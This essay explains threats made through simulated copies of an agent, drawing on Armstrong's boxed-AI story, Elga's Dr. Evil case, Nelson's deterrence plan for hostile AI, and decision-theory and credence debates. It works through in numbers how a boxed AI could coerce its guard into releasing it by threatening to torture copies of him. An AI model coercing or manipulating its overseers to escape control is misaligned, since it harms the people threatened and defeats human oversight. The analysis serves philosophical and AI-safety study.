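# Threatening an Agent by Simulating Copies of It: When Such Threats Work and What the Threatener Must Know

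## What does it mean to threaten an agent through simulated copies of it?

A threat by simulation is an attempt to make an agent do something by running many copies of it, giving every copy the same demand, and mistreating each copy that refuses. The agent cannot tell from its own experience whether it is one of the copies. Philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence have discussed such threats since the early 2000s as a problem in decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose). The usual example is "The AI in a box boxes you", a very short story that AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong published in February 2010.

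In the story, a man named Dave is guarding an AI that can reach the outside world only through a crude text terminal. Dave could release it by pressing a button. He has just declined to and is leaving when three more messages appear on the screen.

The AI first announces that if Dave does not let it out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each for a thousand subjective years. At this point the copies are only hostages. Dave may pity them, but the threat would give a guard who didn't care about copies no reason to let the AI out.

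In the second message, the AI adds that it will start every copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and replay everything he has experienced since, including this conversation. It will begin torturing a copy only if that copy decides not to let the AI out.

Then comes the third message, a question: how certain is Dave that he himself is outside the box?

That question implies that Dave himself may be in danger, because he could be one of the copies. Each copy will remember walking up to the terminal and will read the same green text, so it will have all the evidence Dave has for being flesh and blood. Dave can't conclude that he is the original just because the AI says it *will* make copies, since a copy would read the same words and wrongly conclude that no copies exist yet. Armstrong also asked his readers to consider the case in which Dave knows, from the AI's design,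 that it is trustworthy. In that case, Dave can't take the easiest way out and assume that the AI is bluffing.

### The parts of the threat

The threat requires a *target*, the agent whose behavior someone wants to influence, and a *threatener*, who makes copies of the target and sets their rewards. The *original* is the one instance of the target whose compliance the threatener wants. In the story, this is the Dave whose button is wired to a real lock. A *copy* is a simulated instance that runs the target's program from the same state and sees the same message. The message contains a demand, and every instance that reads it either complies or refuses. The threatener gives low reward to each copy that refuses and does not punish those that comply. The torture, terminals and guards in the story are not essential to the threat.

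*Reward* is whatever the target tries to get more of, measured on a single numerical scale. For Dave it is mostly the absence of torture; for a software agent it may be a number that someone feeds into the program. A *policy* is the rule that determines what the target does for each thing it might observe. Here the only part that matters is whether the target complies or refuses when it reads the threat. The original and its copies run the same program from the same state on the same input, so they share a policy. Unless the program uses randomness, they also act identically.

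Armstrong's wording is imprecise about when the AI makes the copies. Taken literally, the AI makes them only if Dave refuses. It is simpler to have the threatener run its copies whatever the original does, so that only the punishment depends on anyone's answer.

Five quantities describe the stakes. A single set of values will do for all the later calculations.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
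| --- | --- | --- |
| D | reward that the original loses by complying | 1,000 |
| L | reward that each punished copy loses | 10 |
| N | number of copies | 1,000 |
| G | what the threatener gains if the original complies | 1,000 |
| k | what the threatener pays for each copy it punishes | 0.1 |

D and L are on the target's scale, G and k on the threatener's. That D and G are both 1,000 is a convenience and doesn't mean that the threatener gets what the original gives up. The punishment of any one copy is mild, a hundredth of what compliance would cost the original. All thousand copies together stand to lose 10,000, ten times D. Punishing all of them would cost the threatener 100, a tenth of G. (The cost of running the copies in the first place is set at zero.)

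These numbers are based on the simplifying assumption that a copy loses nothing by complying. This is nearly true in Armstrong's story, because a simulated Dave who presses a simulated button releases nothing. It would be false if the demand were, say, to work for a year, because the copy would live through that year too.

Now suppose that the threatener instead took 10 from every copy, whatever the copy did. Someone who reads the message doesn't know whether she is a copy or the original. If she is a copy, she loses 10 whether or not she complies. If she is the original, she loses 1,000 by complying and nothing by refusing. Complying therefore never helps her and might hurt her a great deal, even if she is nearly certain that she is a copy. She has no causal reason to comply, at least if she cares only about what happens to herself. The second of the AI's messages to Dave matters so much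 because it makes each copy's fate depend on that copy's own answer.

### Three ways of choosing

The word "causal" in the last paragraph is doing some work, because decision theorists disagree about what counts as a reason for an act.

An agent that follows *causal decision theory* chooses the act whose causal effects are best, given what it has observed. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (2014), Nate Soares describes how the agent considers each available act in turn, holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, calculates the expected payoff, and takes the act with the highest. He first illustrates this with a fortune teller who really can read people's destinies from their palms. A good destiny is worth $100 and a bad one $10, both are equally likely, and a surgeon will give you a lucky palm for $10. Surgery changes the palm but not the destiny, so the agent expects $45 with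 surgery and $55 without it, and declines.

An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* considers how well it can expect things to go given that it takes each possible act, and chooses the act with the best expected outcome. It counts an act as evidence about the outcome even if the act doesn't cause that outcome.

These are usually equivalent. The standard case in which they differ is Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor predicted that you would take only the closed box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes, and it is right 99% of the time.

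The evidential reasoner treats the choice as evidence about what the closed box contains. Taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000, so the evidential reasoner takes only the closed box. The causal reasoner notes that the choice can't change what the closed box contains. Whatever is in it, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so the causal reasoner takes both and usually gets $1,000.

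An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* chooses the policy that is best as judged before any observation, and then follows it. Judged from before the predictor's forecast, the policy of taking one box is worth $990,000 and the policy of taking both is worth $11,000, so the updateless agent takes one. (This doesn't require an agent to rewrite itself. In the discussion under *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, one reader suspected that such agents must be choosing their own source code, and got the answer that they only choose a strategy.)

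In this version, updateless and evidential reasoners act alike. They act differently if the closed box is made of glass and the predictor fills it only for those who would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million. An evidential reasoner who sees the million already knows what the box contains, so it takes both boxes. A good predictor foresees this, so evidential reasoners mostly find the glass box empty. An updateless agent who sees the million still leaves the $1,000, because that policy gets the box filled. The glass-box version is the better model for threats, because a target chooses after reading the message.

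Newcomb's problem involves a predictor but no copies. Soares also describes a game that an agent plays against a perfect copy of itself. Each player has a token and either gives it up or keeps it. If both give, each gets $200. If both keep, each gets $100. If only one gives, the giver gets nothing and the keeper gets $300. Let p be the probability that the other player gives. Then keeping is worth 300p + 100(1 − p) and giving is worth 200p, so keeping is worth exactly $100 more whatever p is. A causal reasoner therefore keeps its token, and so does its copy, so each gets $100 when both could have had $200. Soares argues that the causal procedure goes wrong by treating the copy's choice as independent of the agent's own. The two choices must be the same because they are logically connected, even though there is no causal path between them. An original and its simulated copies are related in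 the same way, so the choice of decision theory affects how a target should respond to a threat of this kind.

Even a threat to torture every copy, whatever it answers, can give some reasoners a reason to comply. In Armstrong's literal wording, the AI makes copies only if the original refuses. Suppose it then tortures all of them regardless of their answers. If you refuse, either you are the original and have refused, or you are a copy and exist because the original refused. In both cases there are millions of copies and one original, so you should expect to be a copy and to be tortured. If you comply, the original may have complied too, in which case there are no copies and you are the original, and safe. Refusing is therefore evidence that you will be tortured, so an evidential reasoner may well give in. This evidence gives a causal reasoner no reason to comply, because her answer can't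 change whether she is a copy. If the AI instead punishes only the copies that refuse, she also has something at stake, because her answer could affect whether she is tortured.

### Threats, warnings and offers

An unwelcome statement of the form "if you refuse, then…" can be a threat or a warning. In a *threat*, the speaker announces something that would require a sacrifice to carry out and that the speaker would rather not do for its own sake. In a *warning*, the speaker announces something that will happen anyway, because the speaker either has no control over it or would want to do it in any case. In an *offer*, the speaker announces a reward for compliance.

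The message is a threat because k, the cost of punishing each copy, is greater than zero. Punishing a thousand copies at 0.1 each costs the threatener 100, and it gets nothing in return except whatever the announcement achieved. If the threatener enjoyed punishing, k would be negative and the message would be a warning, which the target would have no reason to doubt.

Offers and threats differ in when their maker has to pay. Suppose that the threatener instead gave each complying copy a bonus of 10 and did nothing to the others, and that a bonus also cost 0.1 to provide. Each copy would have the same incentive as before, since complying would leave it 10 better off than refusing. But the offer would cost its maker 100 only if the target complied, while the threat costs its maker 100 only if the target refuses, when there is no longer anything to gain.

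Calling one of these a bonus and the other a penalty assumes a normal level of treatment, and it isn't obvious what that is for simulated copies, since they exist only because the threatener made them. By convention, L measures a punished copy's loss relative to what a complying copy gets.

The same proposal can be a threat from one agent and an offer from another. An AI might create a billion beings, torture them, and propose to stop if the target meets a demand. If it began the torture to get that demand met, the proposal is a threat, and a policy of never complying would have given it no motive to begin. If it began because it likes torture and would have carried on regardless, stopping is a real concession, and both sides may be better off for the deal. To tell which it is, the target has to know what the AI would have done had it expected a refusal, which the target can rarely observe.

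The target may also be unsure whether the threatener will carry out the threat. A *testing threatener* first finds out what the target would do, and drops the threat without punishing anyone if the target would refuse. A *committed threatener* punishes refusing copies even when it knows that the original refuses too. Both can send the same message, so let q be the probability the target assigns to the threatener being committed. The threatener is also unsure how many of the agents it might threaten would give in, so let s be the share of targets that comply. The example doesn't fix q or s, since much of the argument is about what happens as they change.

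### Where the idea came from

Adam Elga seems to have given the first full statement of this kind of threat in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), which he had circulated as a preprint two years earlier. In the paper, a defence force tells a villain on the moon that it has duplicated him and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga mainly wanted to establish a principle about belief, and he used the threat to show why it matters.

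In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed using the same method on a hostile AI. People would publicly promise that if they ever had a friendly AI, they would ask it to simulate the hostile AI they might have built by mistake. The simulated AI would get the observations the real one would have had, up to the point of deciding whether to destroy mankind. They would let it reach its goal if it spared mankind, and switch it off before then if it didn't. A real hostile AI that had read about the promise could not be sure that it wasn't a simulation.

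Nelson worked this out for a version of AIXI-tl, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a reward-maximising agent with bounded computing time. A coin flip decides whether Alice or Bob builds an AI. Alice would succeed in building a friendly one, while Bob would try to and get AIXI-tl by accident. If Bob wins, AIXI-tl acts in the real world. If Alice wins, her AI runs AIXI-tl in a simulation of the world in which Bob won. Taking over without regard for anyone gives the real AIXI-tl an expected reward of 1 and the simulated one 0. Taking over but leaving people a decent life gives 0.999 either way. If AIXI-tl puts probability p on being in the simulation, ruthlessness has an expected reward of 1 − p, so decency is better when p exceeds 0.001. In the notation above, D is 0.001 and L is 0.999, a very small demand backed by a heavy penalty. (Nelson's copy also loses 0.001 by complying, so the simplification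 doesn't quite hold for him.) His original and his copy also never exist in the same world, since the coin produces one or the other, whereas in Elga's case they do.

Rolf Nelson (2007) and Elga apparently developed their ideas separately. In *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson says he found Elga's paper through a link in a comment, two months after he began publishing drafts of his own plan. He noted that Elga thinks, with some discomfort, that the villain should surrender, and guessed that Elga wouldn't surrender in the villain's place. Nelson didn't expect people to accept such reasoning about themselves either, but he hoped a machine might. He thought the chance of success was small but worth having, and listed ways an AI could be immune, such as having a built-in goal of never letting anyone manipulate it through rewards or punishments.

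In both of these versions, the defenders of humanity make the threat. Armstrong's story reversed the roles, so that the AI runs the copies and makes the threat, and most later discussion has followed his version.

The name "simulation capture" is more recent. It comes from a half-serious essay about God and the multiverse, which retold Armstrong's scenario and offered two explanations of why the threat might work. In the first, the original Dave gives in because he doesn't know that he is the original. In the second, perfect copies share a single consciousness, so by running a million of them the AI moves nearly all of Dave into the box and can do as it likes with that part of him. The name fits the second explanation better, but the threat doesn't depend on it, because the first explanation assumes nothing about consciousness except that a copy's experience would feel the same as the original's.

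## Why would the punishment of copies give the original a reason to comply?

Nothing the AI does inside its box can hurt the Dave outside it. The threat can only give the original a reason to comply through what the original believes about its own position or what it cares about. We assume for now that the threatener will certainly carry out the punishment.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In Elga's case, Dr. Evil is planning to destroy the Earth with a bomb launched from his impregnable lunar battlestation when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force. The force has just created a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same letter. If within ten minutes Dup does what would amount to disarming the station and surrendering, the force will treat him well. Otherwise it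 will torture Dup. Dr. Evil knows that the force never sends false or misleading messages, which is presumably why the letter doesn't address him by name.

Dr. Evil could reason as follows: "Dr. Evil and Dup are both in the state of mind I am in now, so I can't be sure which of them I am. If I am Dup and I don't surrender, the force will torture me. My plans for the Earth aren't worth that risk, so I should surrender."

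Or he could hold on to the view he had before the letter came, that he is Dr. Evil and nobody can get into his battlestation. He could then reason that if those people make a duplicate of him, the duplicate will be just as sure of being Dr. Evil as he is, and will be wrong, but that he doesn't care what happens to duplicates.

Elga argues that only the first way of reasoning is correct. It applies even if Dr. Evil is entirely selfish and feels no pity for Dup, because the torture he fears is his own.

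The second way of reasoning depends on trusting one's memories, and Elga uses another case to show how that can go wrong. O'Leary is spending the night locked in the trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking. He would be wrong to conclude that it must be 1:00, because he knows that at 2:00 he will remember none either.

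Dr. Evil and Dup both remember Dr. Evil's childhood. If Dr. Evil believes that the force can duplicate people but can't invent memories, he can still trust these memories as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, but he can't infer from them that he is Dr. Evil. Elga compares him to someone who has received transplanted memories of another person's childhood, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. This person should be confident that somebody once held such a bear, and that it was someone else.

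### How unsure should he be?

Dr. Evil might accept all this and still launch the bomb if he thought the chance that he was Dup was only one in a million. So Elga needs to say how Dr. Evil should divide his *credence*, or degree of belief, between being Dr. Evil and being Dup.

Elga does this using *centred worlds*. A possible world is a complete way for everything to be, and a centred world is a possible world together with a particular person and time. Two centred worlds are *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres couldn't tell from their experiences which of the two situations they were in. Elga's indifference principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. Dr. Evil should therefore give equal credence to being Dup and being Dr. Evil. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) retells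 the story in a discussion of duplicated observers and puts his risk of torture at 50%.

The principle compares only positions within one possible world. Another possible world might contain nothing but a brain in a vat having your present experiences. Elga thinks it would be absurd to be as confident of being that brain as of being yourself, and his principle doesn't imply that you should be. You can reasonably dismiss the lone brain as far-fetched. But if you already believe that the duplicates exist, you can't dismiss the possibility that you are one of them on those grounds, because all the hypotheses about which one you are concern a world with the same contents.

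Elga illustrates the difference with a story the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man is dusting brains in vats when he notices that the program supplying their experiences is labeled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of these brains are in exactly his state of mind, he should wonder whether he is one of them. If there are a great many of them, he should think he probably is.

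### The proof

Elga argues for the principle with three cases about a man named Al, who knows in advance what the experimenters are going to do.

In *Duplication*, researchers create a duplicate of Al while he sleeps. The next morning both wake up, and neither can tell which he is.

In *Toss and Duplication*, the researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, but they duplicate Al however it lands. Since the toss doesn't affect the duplication, Al should be as confident that he is Al here as he is in *Duplication*.

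On waking in *Toss and Duplication*, he has four possibilities to consider, since the coin landed heads or tails and he is either Al or the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about his credences:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, should be 10%.
3. His credence in heads should also be 10% given that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

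Equal credence follows by arithmetic. By claim 2, "tails and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al". By claim 3, so is "tails and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a total credence of 90%, each gets 45%. "Heads and I am Al" gets a ninth of 45%, or 5%, and "heads and I am the duplicate" gets the remaining 5%. Al's total credence that he is Al is 45% plus 5%, or 50%.

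The first two claims are fairly uncontroversial. The third is where the dispute lies, and Elga supports it with another case.

In *Coma*, the researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but they let only one of the two wake up. If the coin lands heads they wake Al, and if it lands tails they wake the duplicate. The other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes up can therefore say, "Either the coin landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am the duplicate." This is the information that appears in claim 3. (Someone may doubt that waking up with this information is the same as waking up first and learning it later. Elga asks them to imagine that both men wake and that one goes into a coma five minutes afterward, and then to shorten the delay until there isn't one.)

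Elga says that the person who wakes up should be 10% confident that the coin landed heads. Al was 10% confident of heads when he went to sleep, and he knew that somebody would wake up feeling exactly like this whichever way the coin landed. In Elga's view, the person who wakes up has therefore neither gained nor lost any information that bears on the coin. If his memories of being Al entitled him to feel relieved that he was the original, then Al could have predicted the night before that whoever woke up would be entitled to the same relief, even if it was the duplicate.

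Elga extends the coin argument to people who are unsure about many other things by applying it to their *conditional* credences. For any two similar positions, he supposes that the person is in one or the other and runs the argument on that supposition.

### From one copy to a thousand

If any two similar positions deserve equal credence, then all of them do. An original and N copies make N + 1 positions, so a target that has read the message should have a credence of 1/(N + 1) that it is the original and N/(N + 1) that it is a copy. Its credence that it is a copy should therefore be 1/2 with one copy and 2/3 with two. *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017) also gets 2/3 for two copies, but from a very different theory of mind. In its version, the defenders make two copies of Dr. Evil's body on Earth, and the three matching bodies share a single mind. His mind will split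 when he opens the door, because one door opens onto a lunar landscape and the others onto an earthly one. He should have a credence of 2/3 that he will see the earthly landscape, just as he would if there were three people.

Consider a target that cares only about its own reward, whichever instance it turns out to be. If it complies, it loses D if it is the original and nothing if it is a copy, so it expects to lose D/(N + 1). If it refuses, it loses nothing if it is the original and L if it is a copy, so it expects to lose N × L/(N + 1). Both are divided by N + 1, so complying is better when

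N × L > D.

In the example, the copies would lose a total of 10,000 if punished, while the original would lose 1,000 by complying. The target is about 99.9% confident that it is a copy, so it expects to lose about 10 by refusing and about 1 by complying, and it complies. With only a hundred copies, it would have been indifferent.

The original therefore gives up 1,000 to avoid a punishment of 10 that it was never going to receive. It hasn't miscalculated, because it couldn't know it was the original. A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning too, because the reasoning treats the target's position as fixed but unknown.

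### Three kinds of concern

Another kind of target cares about the total reward of all its instances. Armstrong describes such an agent in a later paper, *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), using Sleeping Beauty, whom an experimenter may wake more than once without her remembering the earlier awakenings. She may be selfish toward everybody else and want a chocolate bar for herself rather than for Cinderella, but she doesn't care which of her waking selves eats it. In the betting problem Armstrong considers, she makes the same decision as someone who is entirely altruistic.

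The threat can work on a target of this kind even if it is certain that it is the original. Because the target shares its policy with its copies, either they all comply and the original loses D, or they all refuse and the copies lose a total of N × L. The target therefore complies when N × L > D, as the self-interested target does, and it can work this out before any copies exist.

Averaging the reward over the instances would give the same result, since there are N + 1 of them whether the target complies or refuses. The result would change if the threatener made the copies only after a refusal, as in Armstrong's literal wording. Complying would then leave one instance that had lost 1,000, while refusing would leave 1,001 instances that had lost slightly less than 10 each on average (assuming that an unpunished copy does as well as an unpunished original). A target that cared about the average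 would therefore refuse, however many copies there were.

A third kind of target cares only about what happens in the original's world. Suppose Dr. Evil wants only to destroy the actual Earth and doesn't care whether anyone tortures him. If he is Dup, nothing he does in his replica battlestation affects the Earth, but if he is Dr. Evil, surrendering ruins his plan. So he might as well act as though he were Dr. Evil, even if he is almost certain that he isn't. Adding more copies doesn't change this, because it only makes it less likely that his choice affects the Earth, not less important to refuse if it does.

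| What the target cares about | Loss from complying | Loss from refusing | When it complies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| its own reward, whichever instance it is | D/(N + 1), about 1 | N × L/(N + 1), about 10 | N × L > D |
| the total reward of all its instances | D = 1,000 | N × L = 10,000 | N × L > D |
| the original's world only | D/(N + 1), about 1 | 0 | never |

The self-interested target and the one that adds up rewards choose differently if they suspect that the copies don't exist. Suppose that each has a credence of 2% that there are no copies. The self-interested target then has a credence of at least 2% that it is the original, so it expects to lose at least 20 by complying. It can't lose more than 10 by refusing, so it refuses, no matter how many copies the threat involves. The other target expects its instances to lose 98% of 10,000 if they refuse, so it still complies.

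### Is the proof circular?

Several philosophers and physicists have found the *Coma* argument convincing, but Azhar, Guth and Namjoo argue in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) that it assumes its own conclusion.

When Al wakes up in *Coma*, they say, he has lost the information that he is Al and gained the information that his identity depends on how the coin landed. So what he should think about the coin depends on how likely he thought it was that he was Al. Suppose that in *Toss and Duplication* he starts out 90% confident that he is Al and follows Elga's first two claims.

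| Possibility | Al is 50% confident of being Al | Al is 90% confident of being Al |
| --- | --- | --- |
| heads, and I am Al | 5% | 9% |
| heads, and I am the duplicate | 5% | 1% |
| tails, and I am Al | 45% | 81% |
| tails, and I am the duplicate | 45% | 9% |
| credence in heads on waking in *Coma* | 5/(5 + 45) = 10% | 9/(9 + 9) = 50% |

The credences in the right-hand column are consistent. This Al should become much more confident of heads when he wakes in *Coma*, because he was already fairly sure he was Al, and Al wakes only if the coin lands heads. Azhar and colleagues show that his credence in heads stays at 10% only if he began with equal credences. Running their calculation backwards returns whatever credence he started with.

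Elga replied by email that one can avoid the circle by accepting claim 3 as a premise without a defence, if it seems plausible on its own. He finds it plausible and they don't, and both sides were content to leave it there. They agree with him on the practical question that, if there is no reason to favour either hypothesis, equal credence is a sensible default, and Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. They deny only that Dr. Evil is irrational if he starts from a different credence.

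How much this matters depends on the threat. A self-interested target complies when its credence that it is a copy is greater than D/(D + L), which is 1,000/1,010 or about 99% in the example. With 1,000 copies, it would be exactly at this threshold if it thought itself ten times as likely to be the original as to be any particular copy. With a million copies, that ratio would have to be ten thousand to one. But a target could decide to be 50% confident that it is the original however many copies there are. Then a punishment of 10 would never outweigh a cost of 1,000, and the threatener would have to make the punishment of a single copy worse than compliance. Under Elga's principle, many mild punishments can add up even for a target that cares only about itself.

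### Ignorance and odds

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, had already rejected claim 3 for a different reason. He draws on the distinction that the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes made between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each slot a particular probability, whereas nobody has good reason to give a precise probability to a war in the distant future. Weatherson thinks Al also lacks good reason to give a precise probability to any answer about who he is. Saying "I have no evidence either way, so the probability is a half" would treat ignorance as knowledge of the odds.

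Weatherson compares Al to Jane, whose friend Mack has rolled a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows nothing about horses, but she is entitled to a credence of one sixth that the die landed on 2. Then she hears Mack celebrating and realises that his horse has won. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and she has no idea how good horse 2 was, so her opinion about the die becomes as vague as her opinion about the horse. In the same way, Al's opinion about the coin becomes as vague as his opinion about who he is once he learns that one settles the other. Weatherson says that Al's having no reason to raise or lower his credence isn't a reason to leave it where it was.

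Weatherson represents a vague opinion by a range of probabilities. Al can treat the two hypotheses symmetrically by assigning each the range 0.4 to 0.6, or even 0 to 1. On this view, evidence of this sort gives little guidance about what to do.

Punishing copies might still give the original some reason to comply. Suppose that the target assigns the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1 to being a copy, and that it cautiously picks the act with the better worst case. In the example, it could lose 1,000 by complying but at most 10 by refusing, so it refuses however many copies there are. Dr. Evil's worst case is torture if he refuses, so by the same rule a single duplicate is enough to make him surrender. Weatherson's objection therefore weakens threats that rely on many copies more than threats that rely on severe punishment.

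### Infinitely many duplicates, and other puzzles

Weatherson also argues that indifference causes a problem when there are infinitely many duplicates. In his example, Dr. Evil tells a woman named Morgan that he has accidentally made infinitely many duplicates of her and numbered them all. By Elga's principle, she must consider each serial number equally likely to be hers. If that probability is more than zero, the total is infinite, and if it is zero, the total is zero, but the total should be one because she certainly has a number. Morgan therefore has to give up *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of a list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities, even when the list is infinite.

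The problem gets worse if Dr. Evil makes all the Morgans immortal and wipes their memories every fifty years. Each Morgan now has her serial number on her left leg and the number of times her memory has been wiped on her right leg, both in invisible ink. Whatever the left number is, infinitely many right numbers are larger and only finitely many are not, so she should be certain that the right number is larger. By the same reasoning, whatever the right number is, she should be certain that the left number is larger. Some philosophers accept such results. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected countable additivity because it rules out giving every whole number the same probability. Weatherson thinks it more plausible that the indifference principle is false.

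A threatener with a finite computer can't put anyone in Morgan's position, but a case of Weatherson's seems to come closer. Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates of him as he was at the start, and rolls once for both. He keeps doubling the number of duplicates until he rolls a 6 and tortures that whole group. Each Odysseus faces a one in six chance of torture. But the final group always contains more than half of all the Odysseuses who ever exist (one out of one, two out of three, four out of seven), so by indifference each should think he is more likely than not to be in it. These two probabilities conflict. The number of duplicates will be finite with probability 1, but it has no upper limit. If Dr. Evil had to stop after twenty rounds and torture whoever was there, the conflict would disappear, because anyone in the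 last round would be certain of torture. A threatener that announces a definite N doesn't create this conflict either.

Another of Weatherson's examples concerns what it means for two situations to be indistinguishable. A student called Dakota learns that Dr. Evil has duplicated her 999 times and put the thousand Dakotas in a ring of coloured cells, running from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green. Nobody can tell one cell's colour from the next. So she should give equal credence to being in any two neighbouring cells, and by going round the ring she arrives at the conclusion that she is as likely to be in the red cell as in the green one, though she can see that her walls are green. Weatherson offers Elga two ways out. He could deny that neighbouring colours are really indistinguishable. Or he could count two situations as similar only if they are indistinguishable from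 exactly the same situations, which neighbouring cells are not. Exact copies avoid the problem, since they don't differ at all in what they experience. (Imperfect copies may not.)

The principle also has a technical gap because it applies only to completely specific predicaments. Suppose O'Leary has heard of a new chemical element whose half-life could be any number in some range. Each completely specific predicament includes an exact half-life, so each has a probability of zero. He can then be certain that it is 2:00 without giving unequal credence to any two similar predicaments. Dr. Evil could escape the argument in the same way if he learned of such an element. Weatherson suggests that Elga close the gap by applying the principle directly to broader hypotheses such as "it is 1:00" and "it is 2:00".

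Finally, some philosophers don't accept that the original and the copy have the same evidence. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what she knows. If Dr. Evil knows that he is on the moon, this is part of his evidence, and it rules out his being Dup, whose similar belief is false. Weatherson grants that Elga will reject this view of evidence, so the objection mainly reduces the number of people Elga's argument can persuade. Even if the view is correct, it might not help the people it applies to, because Dup would also think he knew he was on the moon and would refuse with equal confidence. And a target that adds up the reward of all its instances would still lose N × L by refusing, whatever the original knew.

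### Beliefs about location as degrees of concern

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further than any of these critics and argues that reason never requires a particular division of credence between Dr. Evil and Dup. When someone wakes up without an alarm, there is only one time at which she woke, and facts about how people sleep make some times more likely than others. But no physical process places a person in Dr. Evil or in Dup, and beyond the facts about each of them, there is no further fact for the credence to be about.

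A common defence of equal credence is that if everyone in such a group bets according to it, most of them will win. Adlam replies that this is a good reason only for someone who wants the whole group to do well. She imagines five copies of a woman, numbered 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, who spend a year in comas and are fed in proportion to their numbers, so that they end up differing greatly in mass. On waking, each bets on which number she has before she can find out how heavy she is. If the copies want to win as many bets as possible between them, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will be right. If they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, they should all bet on 10. No experiment could show that either choice was wrong. Adlam concludes that for practical purposes these credences just represent how much the person cares about each of her possible selves, and that any weights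 are permissible as long as none is negative.

If she is right, it makes no practical difference whether the target worries that it is a copy or cares about its copies. Suppose the target gives the original a weight of 1 and each copy a weight of w. Then complying is better when w × N × L > D. A target that cares equally about every instance has w = 1, and one that cares only about the original's world has w = 0. In the example, the target complies if w is more than 0.1. This is the same ten-to-one ratio as before, but here it measures how much the target cares about its copies rather than how strongly it believes it is one.

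Adlam gives a case in which a weight of zero seems reasonable. Some physical theories imply that random fluctuations produce huge numbers of "Boltzmann brains", which have the same experiences as you but mostly last only a moment. They won't be around to enjoy anything they win, so you might as well bet as though you weren't one of them. This reason doesn't apply to punished copies, because they last long enough to suffer. Dr. Evil may have some other reason not to care about Dup, or he may need no reason at all. But if he refuses on that basis, the force will torture Dup, who will remember deciding that Dup didn't matter.

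### Counter-copies

Elga also notes that Dr. Evil could have protected himself. Before the letter arrived, he could have installed hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in the same state of mind as his own, and arranged to torture any that surrendered. On reading the letter, he would have thought he was probably one of those brains and would have refused to surrender.

A referee objected that Dr. Evil knows about the brains only because he remembers installing them, so if he trusts this memory, he should also be able to trust that he was the one who installed them. Elga again answers that the memory is good evidence about what Dr. Evil did, but not about who is remembering it.

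In general, suppose that a defender runs M extra copies of the target, which read the same message and each get R more for refusing than for complying. R can be a bonus for refusing or, as with Dr. Evil's brains, a penalty for giving in. There are now 1 + N + M positions. Complying costs the target D if it is the original and R if it is one of the defender's copies, while refusing costs it L if it is one of the threatener's. Giving every position equal weight, the target complies only when

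N × L > D + M × R.

In the example, N × L exceeds D by 9,000. If R is 10, 900 counter-copies make the target indifferent, and one more makes it refuse. If R is 1,000, nine make it indifferent. If the threatener doubled its copies to 2,000, these numbers would rise to 1,900 and 19. Counter-copies don't affect the decision of a target that cares only about the original's world, but such a target doesn't need them to resist the threat.

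The defender doesn't have to make its copies beforehand. Dave could make a promise like Nelson's, to have a future friendly AI run very many copies of his conversation at the terminal and reward every Dave who keeps the box closed. The AI threatening him has only the hardware in its box, while a later civilisation might have much of a galaxy to work with. If Dave believes that he can and will keep this promise, he should think it more likely that he is in one of the pleasant simulations than in one of the nasty ones. But the AI could make a similar promise about what it will do if it gets out some other way.

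Elga saw that both sides could keep adding copies. The Philosophy Defense Force could have answered Dr. Evil's hundreds of brains with thousands of its own, and he could have answered those with millions. Once the numbers are this large, D hardly matters, and the target's decision depends on whether N × L or M × R is greater. The outcome then depends on who can run more copies and treat them more extremely, rather than on what the threatener demands. Elga admitted he was uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race", a term he credited to Stephanie Lewis.

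## Why must the threatener know the target's policy?

Each side in a brain race needs a working model of the target, because a target that thinks differently from the copies will soon work out that it isn't one of them. A threatener with such a model can also use it to find out whether the target would give in.

### From copying to knowing

If the AI wants Dave to doubt that he is outside the box, each copy has to remember Dave's life and see the same green text.

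This makes the copies' experience match Dave's only until the end of the message. Dave then thinks about what to do, and he experiences his own thinking. If the copies ran on a different program, their thoughts would soon differ from his, and he might be able to tell from the difference that he wasn't one of them. For his doubt to last until he decides, the copies have to think what he thinks. The straightforward way to do this is to run his program from his state. If the program doesn't use randomness, each copy will then give the same answer as Dave.

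So before writing to the real Dave, the AI can run one copy, show it the message and see whether it presses the button. The threat in the running example calls for 1,000 copies, but the AI would learn nothing more from the other 999.

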